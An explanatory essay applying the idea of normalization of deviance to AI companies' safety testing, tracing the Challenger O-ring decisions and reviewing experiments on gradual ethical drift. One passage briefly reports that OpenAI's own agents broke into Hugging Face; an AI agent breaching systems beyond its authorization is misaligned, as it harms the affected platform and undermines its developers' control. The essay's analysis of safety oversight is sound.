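# Normalization of deviance in AI safety teams

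## What normalization of deviance means, and what AI safety teams are supposed to check

Normalization of deviance occurs when an organization knowingly accepts a departure from its own standard, sees no harm result, and then treats the accepted level as the standard for its next decision. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan named the process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 with a booster design that had shown damage on earlier flights. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died. Researchers have since looked for the same process in hospitals, railways, nuclear plants and the oil industry, and more recently in the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

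Vaughan recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she wanted a case of an organization breaking rules, and the official inquiry seemed to offer one. But in the archives she found that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision procedure. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she attributes the disaster to mistake, not misconduct. Over several years, engineers and managers had built up a shared view of the boosters that let them keep flying as though all was well, although the hardware kept coming back with signs of trouble.

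NASA's hardware deviated from its design, which had predicted no such damage, but the agency's staff followed the rules for making decisions. Similarly, an AI company may have standards for its model, such as staying below a certain level of dangerous ability, and standards for its work, such as running certain tests before release. It can carefully follow the standards for its work while the model fails to meet its own.

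### What the term leaves out

Corporate wrongdoing is usually explained by what sociologists call the amoral calculator, a manager who weighs the likely penalty against the likely gain and breaks the rule when the gain is greater. The textbook case is the Ford Pinto, where an internal memo compared the cost of redesigning the car with the cost of deaths, valued at $200,000 each. Vaughan tested this explanation on *Challenger* by checking the three most controversial apparent rule violations against NASA's own rulebook. She found that all three complied, in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. The word "waiver" caused some of the confusion. At NASA, a waiver was a formal decision, with its own procedure, to proceed although a stated requirement was not met, but members of the inquiry thought it meant that somebody had recklessly dismissed a requirement.

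The distinction matters for preventing accidents because fines and dismissals can deter a person who calculates, but do much less to deter one who believes he is following the rules. Vaughan doubts that calculators are as common as the law assumes. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies that found careful weighing of pros and cons in only two. Knowledge of a violation doesn't rule out normalization, however. In a price-fixing conspiracy among makers of heavy electrical equipment, the executives knew they were breaking the law and still regarded their conduct as normal for the industry. Concealment, or a calculation about getting caught, is better evidence of plain misconduct.

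A single lapse is also different from normalization of deviance. A tester who skips a check on a bad night may cause a disaster, but the check is still required the next morning. The popular account of *Challenger* treats the decision on the eve of launch as a single lapse, while Vaughan treats it as the last in a series of decisions that began in 1977.

Some organizations decide their old standard was wrong and say so. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its main safety policy in February 2026 and dropped some earlier commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, defends the change on balance, on the grounds that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company won't follow in practice. Anthropic also keeps a dated public log of its revisions. An April 2026 entry records that the trust that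 helps oversee the company gained the power to approve its choice of external reviewers. Critics who think a revision is bad can compare the old text with the new and argue about it.

Even when every revision to a standard is public, the standard can end up far from where it started if each revision is justified only by comparison with the previous one. Norm drift is the neutral term for this cumulative change. Normalization of deviance is one cause, and honest learning is another.

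In a December 2025 essay, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's phrase to the growing trust that vendors and users place in unreliable model output, rather than to the work of safety teams. Willison (2025) discusses the essay in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*.

### What a safety team does between training and release

When a company finishes training a model, nobody fully knows what it can do. Finding out is the job of the safety team, the staff who test models for dangerous behaviour, set safeguards and advise on release. These staff may not all work in one department, because companies divide the work differently and reorganize often. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had disbanded its team for catastrophic risks at the end of July 2026 and spread the work across other teams. OpenAI disputes this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI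 split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

The work starts with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. To test for biological weapons risk, for example, testers may put expert-written questions to the model, or run a trial that measures how much better novices do at a task with the model's help. A low score means little unless the testers have tried hard to raise it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes the usual methods of doing so, such as fine-tuning the model to stop refusing harmful requests, giving it software tools, and improving the prompts. Even then, OpenAI's policy treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what the model might do when other people use it. All of this takes staff time and computing power in the weeks when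 the rest of the company is waiting to release the model.

The team then compares the results with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which the company has said it will require stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give meaningful help to a novice (someone with only a basic technical background) in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model that reaches High must have safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must have them while it is still in development. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the group only makes recommendations and others make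 the final decision.

Around release, the company publishes a system card (some call it a model card), which reports the tests and safeguards. The card is all that most outsiders see of the process.

### Which standards there are to depart from

Companies set out the thresholds, and the promises attached to them, in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when they appear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates back to September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. METR counted twelve companies with such a policy at the end of 2025.

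The twelve differ in how much they promise. Only nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. xAI, Elon Musk's company, set numerical limits. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds for flexibility. A numerical limit can be undemanding, as xAI's second arguably is, but anyone with the test result can see whether the model met it. A qualitative threshold depends on how reviewers interpret words like "meaningful" or "significant", and their interpretation can shift over the years even if the text stays the same.

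The texts change too, so a decision has to be checked against the version in force that day. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the company insisted that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

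Below the frameworks, companies have internal procedures such as test plans, sign-off rules and monitoring requirements. Outsiders rarely see these unless the company describes them. OpenAI described one in the same announcement, when it made a form of close monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A rule that adds this much computing is exposed to production pressure, which is the influence of schedules, budgets and competitors on safety decisions.

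Some laws now apply as well. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice agree to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and to proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. GovAI points out that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for all three. In California, at least, this means that a company can loosen part of its legal duty by loosening its own framework.

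### Four questions for any case

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, published in September, as the first sustained application of Vaughan's idea to frontier AI development that they know of. They argue that AI companies have all the conditions behind *Challenger* and two other technological disasters, including production pressure and the habit of treating past success as proof of safety. They acknowledge that their contribution is conceptual, that they have no decision records from inside a company, and that the public evidence fits honest learning as well as normalization. They offer only a partial test for telling the two apart. They also note that engineers could inspect a shuttle seal and measure its erosion, but many of the relevant properties of an AI model are hard to measure.

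Conditions that favour a process don't show that the process has happened. For that one has to take particular decisions and ask:

1. Was there a stated standard?
2. Did those responsible know of the departure?
3. Did they accept it through normal procedure?
4. Did the accepted level become the comparison for the next decision?

People can disagree even about whether a standard exists. In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex became the company's first model to reach High in cybersecurity. Outside experts claimed that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against misalignment, roughly the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that those safeguards apply only when a model has high cyber ability "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's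 rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes both positions. If OpenAI read its framework correctly, it did not depart from a standard, so there was no deviance to normalize. Even if the critics were right, it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI thought at the time that the company was departing from one.

Knowledge is hard to judge because organizations spread it thinly, so it matters who knew and how much. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that division of labour and hierarchy keep information from the people who decide, without anyone hiding it. Several employees can each act properly and still together cause a breach that none of them sees, which would be a failure of coordination. At NASA, the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters knew about the damage, while senior administrators mostly knew what this group told them.

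The question about procedure separates normalization from concealment. A waiver, a signed review or a decision recorded in meeting minutes suggests that people thought the departure was legitimate, while a deleted test result suggests that they didn't.

All of this could also be true of a sensible exception. A company might know that it is about to break one of its rules, review the matter and go ahead once for good reasons. The fourth question is decisive because it concerns the baseline, the level against which people compare a new departure. A fixed baseline stays at the original standard, while a moving one shifts to whatever the organization accepted last.

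Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a company requires ten days of testing and its reviewers will accept a cut of up to a fifth. If they always measure from the original ten days, every release gets at least eight. If they measure from the previous release, the testing time can fall to 8, 6.4, 5.1, 4.1 and then 3.3 days. After those five releases, two thirds of the testing is gone, even though no reviewer approved a cut of more than a fifth and nobody had to choose the final figure or even notice it. In general, if S is the original standard and d is the largest fraction reviewers will cut, the level can't fall below S(1 − d) with a fixed baseline, but it can fall to S(1 − d)ⁿ after n decisions if the baseline moves each time.

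NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a moving baseline. Foam strikes violated the design specification, but once engineers had accepted the first one, they took later strikes as evidence that the design was behaving as predicted. NASA used the reassuring label "in-family" for anomalies within past experience, which grew with every strike the shuttle survived. Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, so it applies her theory to a second set of records rather than confirming it independently.

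Engineers should learn from experience, and a long run of safe flights is some evidence of safety. But the Board criticized NASA's engineers for understanding what was happening to the foam and the seals but never why. They could learn from each safe return that this much damage had been survivable, but very little about how much margin remained. A company that has found out why a rule was too strict can write the reason down and change the rule openly.

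Published AI frameworks contain both fixed and moving baselines. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical help compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and that baseline stays the same even as capable models become common. Google DeepMind's framework, in the version that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, allows the company to judge its protection of a model adequate if it matches the protection other models of similar capability receive. If every developer relied on a clause like that, each could keep satisfying it while security across the industry got worse.

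## How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

Each of the shuttle's two boosters burned solid fuel inside a stack of cylindrical steel segments. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, supplied the segments, and crews joined them at the Kennedy Space Center. Engineers called these connections field joints because they were assembled away from the factory. A tongue on one segment fitted into a groove on the next, and two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, closed the gap between them. Putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to push the putty toward the rings, compressing the air in between and forcing the first ring, called the primary, into the gap. The secondary ring was a backup in case the primary didn't seal.

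According to the official inquiry, the Rogers Commission's 1986 *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rubber O-rings, let alone burn them. The original standard therefore allowed no O-ring damage. The commission concluded that *Challenger* broke apart because a field joint near the bottom of its right booster leaked. By the time of the accident, NASA had been flying with damaged O-rings for more than four years.

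### Vaughan's five steps

Vaughan, in the 2015 edition of *The Challenger Launch Decision*, describes the decisions about this joint as a sequence that kept repeating:

1. A signal of potential danger appears.
2. Officials formally acknowledge the increased risk.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

If the shuttle comes back safely, the flight becomes evidence at the next review. The formal acceptance also produces a document that later reviewers can cite instead of arguing the matter again.

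At NASA, the middle steps took place in the Flight Readiness Review, held before every launch. The contractor certified its hardware, and the case then went to the booster managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama (Level III), the shuttle program manager in Houston (Level II), and finally headquarters (Level I).

### How the backup seal lost its status, 1977 to 1983

In 1977, engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that pressure would tighten the joint, but the joint opened by up to 0.052 inches, an effect engineers called joint rotation. At this stage people were still comparing the hardware with the design, and the joint had not behaved as designed. Thiokol doubted that the effect would cause much trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, thought leaving the design alone was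 unacceptable. He drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed, warning of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The Commission found no reply to them.

In 1980, a certification committee asked for more tests of the joint. NASA replied that it had already verified the joint sufficiently, citing laboratory tests, burst tests and seven ground firings of motors, along with thicker shims and larger O-rings. NASA was now judging the joint by whether the test motors had held together rather than by what the design predicted. It then classified the joint as Criticality 1R, meaning that the joint's failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup (the "R" stood for redundancy). Yet NASA acknowledged in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once the pressure passed about 40% of its expected maximum.

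The first erosion in flight occurred in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission. Hot gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring from a field joint in a recovered booster. The Commission found neither the formal acknowledgement nor the formal acceptance that Vaughan's sequence would lead one to expect before the next flight. No level of the next Flight Readiness Review considered the erosion, and Marshall didn't give it a number in its problem-tracking system. No one seems to have made a recorded decision about the most important departure, from no damage to some. Thiokol began testing the putty, the suspected cause of the erosion, in mid-1982, after the third flight.

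The loss of redundancy fits the five steps much better. New tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right and that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had rotated. In December they removed the "R". The joint now conflicted with a written shuttle requirement from 1977 that such systems be able to survive one failure, so the programme needed a waiver. The argument for continuing to fly relied on a comparison with the joint of the Titan III, a reliable Air Force rocket with a single O-ring. The comparison was loose because the Titan's insulation fitted tightly together and its designers had not intended the ring to take most of the pressure. Headquarters approved the waiver on 28 March 1983, and the next shuttle flew on 4 April. Two officials told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that mission go ahead, although the man who signed it denied any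 connection.

People continued to believe the joint had a backup seal after NASA officially stopped relying on one. Glynn Lunney, who then managed the shuttle programme at Level II, testified that he had expected both seals to work except in joints where an unlucky combination of dimensions left only one. Thiokol and Marshall documents still classified the joint as 1R, meaning it had a backup, long after NASA had dropped that classification. Reviewers could therefore treat damage to the primary ring as tolerable because there was a secondary ring.

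### How zero damage became 0.090 inches

In February 1984, mission 41-B came back with erosion on a primary ring in a field joint and another in a nozzle joint, where the nozzle meets the motor. This time Thiokol filed a problem report. The company had calculated that a jet of hot gas through a hole in the putty could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring missing 0.095 inches had held against 3,000 pounds per square inch. The damage on 41-B was about 0.05 inches at its deepest, well below the calculated maximum, so headquarters accepted the possibility of some erosion on the next flight.

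Keith Coates, an engineer at Marshall, complained that Thiokol had not supplied the data to justify its confidence in a degraded ring. NASA's deputy administrator ordered a formal review of the seals, with an answer due by the end of May 1984. The final answer came in August 1985, after the shuttle had flown eight more times.

Some of the damage came from a safety check. To confirm that the rings were sealing, technicians pumped air into the space between them. Higher pressure made the putty less likely to mask a bad seal, but it also blew more holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. Only one field joint had shown a problem in the first nine flights. After the test pressure rose to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half the missions had erosion or blow-by (hot gas slipping past a ring before it seals) in a field joint. At the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage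 rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the pressure increased. Thiokol and NASA knew about this side effect. Accepting a little erosion in return for a properly tested seal was reasonable if the erosion had a limit, which is why the 0.090-inch figure mattered so much.

Mission 51-C launched on 24 January 1985 with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest of any launch to that date. Hot gas got past the primary ring in two field joints, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, found the grease between the rings as black as coal. He thought this was far more serious than the earlier damage, because it meant a ring was eroding before it had finished sealing.

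Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. It still concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable", partly because the damage was consistent with earlier erosion data. It also noted that Florida had just had the worst temperature change in its history. An 18-page briefing to the shuttle managers at Marshall became a single chart at headquarters, with no mention of temperature. The chart listed the risk as acceptable because of limited exposure and redundancy, and it cited the review before mission 41-C as its authority, so a previous acceptance was now serving as the standard.

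Thiokol then ran bench tests on how quickly a squeezed O-ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the testers stopped. In a booster, the ring had to seal within a fraction of a second.

### A launch constraint, waived six times

Mission 51-B, flown in April 1985, produced a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly through luck. When Thiokol opened one of its nozzle joints in June, it found that the primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The secondary ring had eroded by 0.032 inches but held. The primary ring's erosion was nearly twice the original calculated maximum of 0.090 inches, which Thiokol had since lowered to 0.070.

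Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint stood until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to think it wouldn't recur. Mulloy then waived it for each later flight, six in a row before *Challenger*. He told the Commission that under the constraint, reviewers had to ask whether the latest damage was "within our experience base" and whether the earlier analysis still held. Under that test, each flight that survives new damage makes the next one easier to approve.

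Thiokol and Marshall also had an engineering argument for accepting the damage. They concluded that the nozzle joint's leak check, at 100 pounds per square inch, had been too weak to reveal a ring that could not seal, so they raised the pressure to 200, which the field joints already had. Mulloy pointed out that the 0.090-inch limit had only ever applied to a ring that sealed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, argued that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joint was also suspect. I think most readers of the exchange would side with Ride, but Mulloy had an explanation and had not simply ignored the damage.

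Boisjoly was no longer reassured, and in a memo of 31 July 1985 he called the policy of flying "without fear of failure" a mistake and warned that the same failure in a field joint could cost lives. On 19 August, Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a full history of the erosion. They described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as "most critical", but still recommended flying while work on a fix continued. The Commission thought this briefing alone should have led headquarters to demand a correction before the next launch.

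In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to propose closing the long-open problems in the tracking system, including the O-rings. Thiokol's Brian Russell wrote the request although the seals still had no fix. When the Commission asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he rejected the idea, but staff entered the problem as closed on 23 January 1986 anyway, so the constraint never came up in *Challenger*'s review.

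### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager in Utah, learned how cold the night in Florida would be. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. He called the engineers together, and that evening 34 people in three locations joined a conference call, according to Aerossurance.

According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, Boisjoly argued on the call that cold would harden the rubber and slow the primary ring, so the joint might open too far for the secondary ring to seal it. He compared sealing with a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. He couldn't quantify the danger when asked, and another participant pointed out that an October flight had suffered blow-by at 75°F. The managers compared only the flights with damage, so they missed a link with temperature that the undamaged flights would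 have made much clearer.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. That was the O-ring temperature on mission 51-C, the coldest launch so far and the one with the worst blow-by in a field joint, and no test had established it as a safe limit. Even the engineers who wanted to stop the launch set their limit at the coldest temperature NASA had already accepted.

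George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but wouldn't launch against it. Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature and that Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules. He said the shuttle might have to wait until April under such a rule. In his view, existing practice was the standard, and anyone who wanted to depart from it had to justify doing so.

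Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading anyone. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision. They reasoned that the primary ring could tolerate losing three times as much rubber as in the worst earlier case, and that the secondary would be in position to seal if the primary failed. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. Marshall's shuttle project manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke.

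Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that the engineers couldn't have proved the seals would fail, since five of them held even on the day of the accident.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, made a different argument while his colleagues were off the line. He said he could see why NASA disputed the 53°F limit, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because such a large mass of propellant would barely cool in several hours of extreme cold. He was appealing to a fixed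 baseline, but he and Mulloy disagreed about which temperature it applied to. The Commission estimated that the joint was at 31°F when the shuttle launched.

None of this reached the officials who gave final approval. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, about rough seas in the booster recovery area, but he didn't mention the O-rings. He considered that question resolved at his own level. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known.

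### Feynman on the "safety factor"

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman attacked the claim that the O-rings had a safety factor of three. The claim rested on experiments in which a ring failed only when it was cut as deep as its radius, while erosion in flight had reached about a third of that depth. Engineers build a safety factor into a bridge to cover unexpected loads and flaws in the material. Feynman argued that if a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built for, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design didn't allow for any cracks. By the same reasoning, the O-rings had no safety factor, because their design didn't allow for any erosion.

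The margin also depended on which numbers were used to calculate it. Mulloy compared the deepest cut that had still sealed in tests, 0.125 inches, with the worst erosion seen in a field joint, 0.053 inches, and put the margin at a factor of two and a half. Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, reminded him that the flight reviews had originally relied on a ring sealing with 0.095 inches missing, against a predicted maximum erosion of 0.090 inches, which gives a factor of 1.06.

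Feynman had little faith in the prediction. In the model, erosion was proportional to heat raised to the power 0.58, an exponent obtained by fitting a line to data on a similar material. Some of the data points lay a factor of two above or below the line, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. Double the 0.090-inch maximum is 0.180 inches, well beyond the deepest cut that Mulloy could cite. Feynman objected to officials taking survival as proof of safety without understanding why the erosion varied so much between flights and joints, not to learning from flights as such.

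He found the same "gradually decreasing strictness" in the shuttle's main engines, which had nothing to do with Thiokol. The original rule allowed an engine to run for a given time only if two samples had each run twice that long without failure. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the point at which testers had found the earliest cracks, dropping the factor of two. Some then argued that a crack shouldn't count as a failure unless the blade broke. The similar history of the engines makes it harder to blame the O-ring decisions on a few people at Marshall and Thiokol.

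### Did managers normalize the risk or override the engineers?

The Rogers Commission's explanation overlaps with Vaughan's. It found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted escalating risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". But it put more weight than Vaughan did on flawed decision-making and poor communication, and it concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, sums up the Commission's view as that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

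In *System Effects*, a later chapter on both shuttle accidents, Vaughan argues that each decision to keep flying made sense to the people making it. The shuttle was still experimental, so parts came back with anomalies after every mission, and O-ring erosion didn't stand out as it does in hindsight.

Boisjoly and McDonald described a more direct conflict. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching, and that he felt the managers were under a lot of pressure. According to the Online Ethics Center, he also described Mason as pressing for the launch. McDonald told the Rogers Commission that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data, while Mulloy insisted that Thiokol itself had asked for the break. All of them testified after seven people had died, with reputations at stake, so the documents from before the accident deserve more weight than anyone's memory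 of the tone of the call.

Those documents mostly support Vaughan's account of the years before the launch. The 1983 waiver, the 1984 erosion limit and the 1985 briefings are dated records of engineers and managers accepting known damage and telling others about it. People don't usually give headquarters a full history of something they think is shameful. The documents fit her account less well for 1981, when no one recorded a decision about the first erosion.

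The documents also contradict the strongest version of her argument, which Psych Safety, a website on safety research, summarizes as a finding that no rules were broken. The Commission cited a NASA requirement that launch constraints be reported to Level II, and found that Marshall had not reported its own. Aldrich also testified that the 1985 discussions between Marshall and headquarters had bypassed his office, contrary to the documented reporting channels. These lapses mean that NASA's procedures worked less well than that summary suggests, but they don't show that anyone knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

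The testimony about the final night supports Boisjoly and McDonald on the main point. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching, at least two of them kept objecting, and four managers reversed the recommendation. Lund's own testimony confirms that the burden of proof had switched. Normalization helps explain why the managers found the risk tolerable, but it doesn't remove their responsibility for the reversal. *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020), which discusses Boisjoly's case, similarly traces the acceptance of once-unacceptable risks to management practice and treats that as an ethical failure.

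Boisjoly's testimony also contains some of the best evidence for Vaughan's argument. The main chart he showed that night came word for word from the August briefing at headquarters, where it had been part of the case for continuing to fly. He told the Commission that he had been comfortable with flying under normal circumstances, by which he meant "within the data base we had".

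## Why a series of small steps is accepted where one large step would be refused

The engineers and managers in the *Challenger* case repeatedly compared new damage with damage they had already accepted, and they took each safe return as evidence that the joint was safe. Both habits are common far outside rocketry and sensible in moderation, but each can go wrong without the other. For example, a company can shorten its tests a little at a time before it has released anything, or read too much into a clean safety record without having changed its tests.

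### How 100 days of testing become 27

A moving baseline erodes testing even when nobody uses the full allowance. Suppose a safety team tests a new model for 100 days before release, and the company accepts any testing period within 20% of the previous one, but each release shortens the period by only 15%. (Once more, the numbers are invented.)

| Release | Days of testing | Cut from previous release | Cut from original 100 days |
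|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 72 | 15% | 28% |
| 3 | 61 | 15% | 39% |
| 4 | 52 | 15% | 48% |
| 5 | 44 | 15% | 56% |
| 6 | 38 | 15% | 62% |
| 7 | 32 | 15% | 68% |
| 8 | 27 | 15% | 73% |

No step broke the rule, but the same rule would have required reviewers to refuse 27 days of testing if somebody had proposed it at the start. The second release, which cut testing to 72 days, would have broken a limit fixed at 80% of the original period.

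The cuts also shrink in absolute terms, from 15 days for the first to fewer than five for the eighth, so the requests sound more modest as less testing remains.

People have decent reasons for comparing with the last release. They remember it and have its schedule and staffing plan to hand, and the original 100 days of testing may date from a time when the tests ran more slowly. If better tools halve the work, 50 days may be as good as 100 were. But the rule limits only the size of each cut, so nobody has to give such a reason. A reviewer who approved the last cut may also find it awkward to refuse a similar one, because refusing suggests the earlier approval was a mistake. Staff who joined at the sixth release may never have heard of the 100 days.

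Reviewers who applied the rule perfectly would still end up at 27 days, so the result doesn't depend on bias or carelessness. Psychologists have studied whether people judge this way even when no rule requires it.

### Experiments on gradual change

The experiments closest to a safety reviewer's job are the least reliable. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) wanted to know whether an auditor would accept a client's exaggeration more readily if it grew slowly, but the participants, mostly students, judged photographs of jars of pennies.

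In the first of four experiments, 76 people each saw 16 photographs of a jar holding about $10, with an estimate of its contents underneath. To approve an estimate, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but faced a one-in-ten chance of a check and a $5 penalty if the estimate was too far out. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to about $14. The other group's estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. From then on, both groups saw the same inflated estimates. The gradual group approved 52% of them and the abrupt group 24%.

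In both groups, approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents and carried an expected penalty of 50 cents, so someone who cared only about money would have approved it. In the fourth experiment, Gino and Bazerman instead paid 65 people $1 for each correct judgment. Approvals fell sharply, but the gap between the groups remained, at 19% against 3%.

The second experiment also tested whether the gradual group had come to believe the inflated figures. After approving estimates for 12 rounds, the 74 participants made their own, earning money only if they came within 10% of the truth. The gradual group's guesses averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23. The amount the gradual group believed was in the jar had therefore moved about a quarter of the way to $14, so many of its members had presumably approved figures they didn't fully believe.

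These results now provide little evidence. According to Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's collaborators report what they know about the data behind their joint papers, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, and Bazerman never had the raw data. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote there that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that it had not confirmed the original result. He added that he no longer stood by the paper's claims.

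Harvard Business School's internal investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, according to *The Fraudulent Science of Success*. Gino denies wrongdoing. The failed replication covered only one of the 2009 experiments and doesn't show that anyone fabricated data. Still, one of the paper's two authors has disowned it, so it is a poor basis for claims about how safety reviewers behave.

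The other main study, *The slippery slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015), doesn't involve Gino and concerns people's own cheating rather than their tolerance of other people's. In one of its four experiments, 73 college students solved maths problems over three rounds, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. A hidden code let the researchers match each answer sheet to its worksheet. One group could take $2.50 per correct answer in every round. A second group got nothing for two rounds and then $2.50. The third group's rate rose from $0.25 to $1.00 to $2.50. The group whose rate rose gradually cheated at double the rate of the others, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*.

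Welsh and his colleagues attribute the difference to moral disengagement, which roughly means talking oneself out of feeling that an act is wrong. Reeck and Ariely (2025) explain in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* that Welsh's team measured it by asking students about their rationalizations just before the last chance to cheat. The effect weakened when participants first wrote down an outcome they strongly wanted to avoid and how they would avoid it.

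Reeck and Ariely studied a longer series of choices. In each of 100 trials, they asked 36 students which side of a box held more dots, and paid ten times as much for answering "right" as for answering "left", whether or not the answer was correct. Nineteen of the students eventually began giving the better-paid answer every time. Their response times then dropped from about 0.7 seconds to 0.4, which suggests that they had stopped looking at the dots. Reeck and Ariely also reanalyzed earlier experiments and found that gradual change made this switch to constant cheating more likely, though this isn't a new replication because it relies on older data.

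Other experiments found the opposite. In four studies reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when they could do so immediately than when they had first engaged in minor corruption. Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, contrasts this result with the common belief that breaking a small rule makes it easier to break a larger one. One possible reason is that a person needs only one excuse for a single large bribe, but a new excuse for each bribe in a series.

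Actual auditors also did not behave as the penny-jar experiment would predict. In *Why financial executives do bad things*, auditors assessed decisions by executives who were tempted to misreport earnings. Their assessments did not depend on whether the misreporting had grown out of smaller indiscretions, but they saw a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a bad tone.

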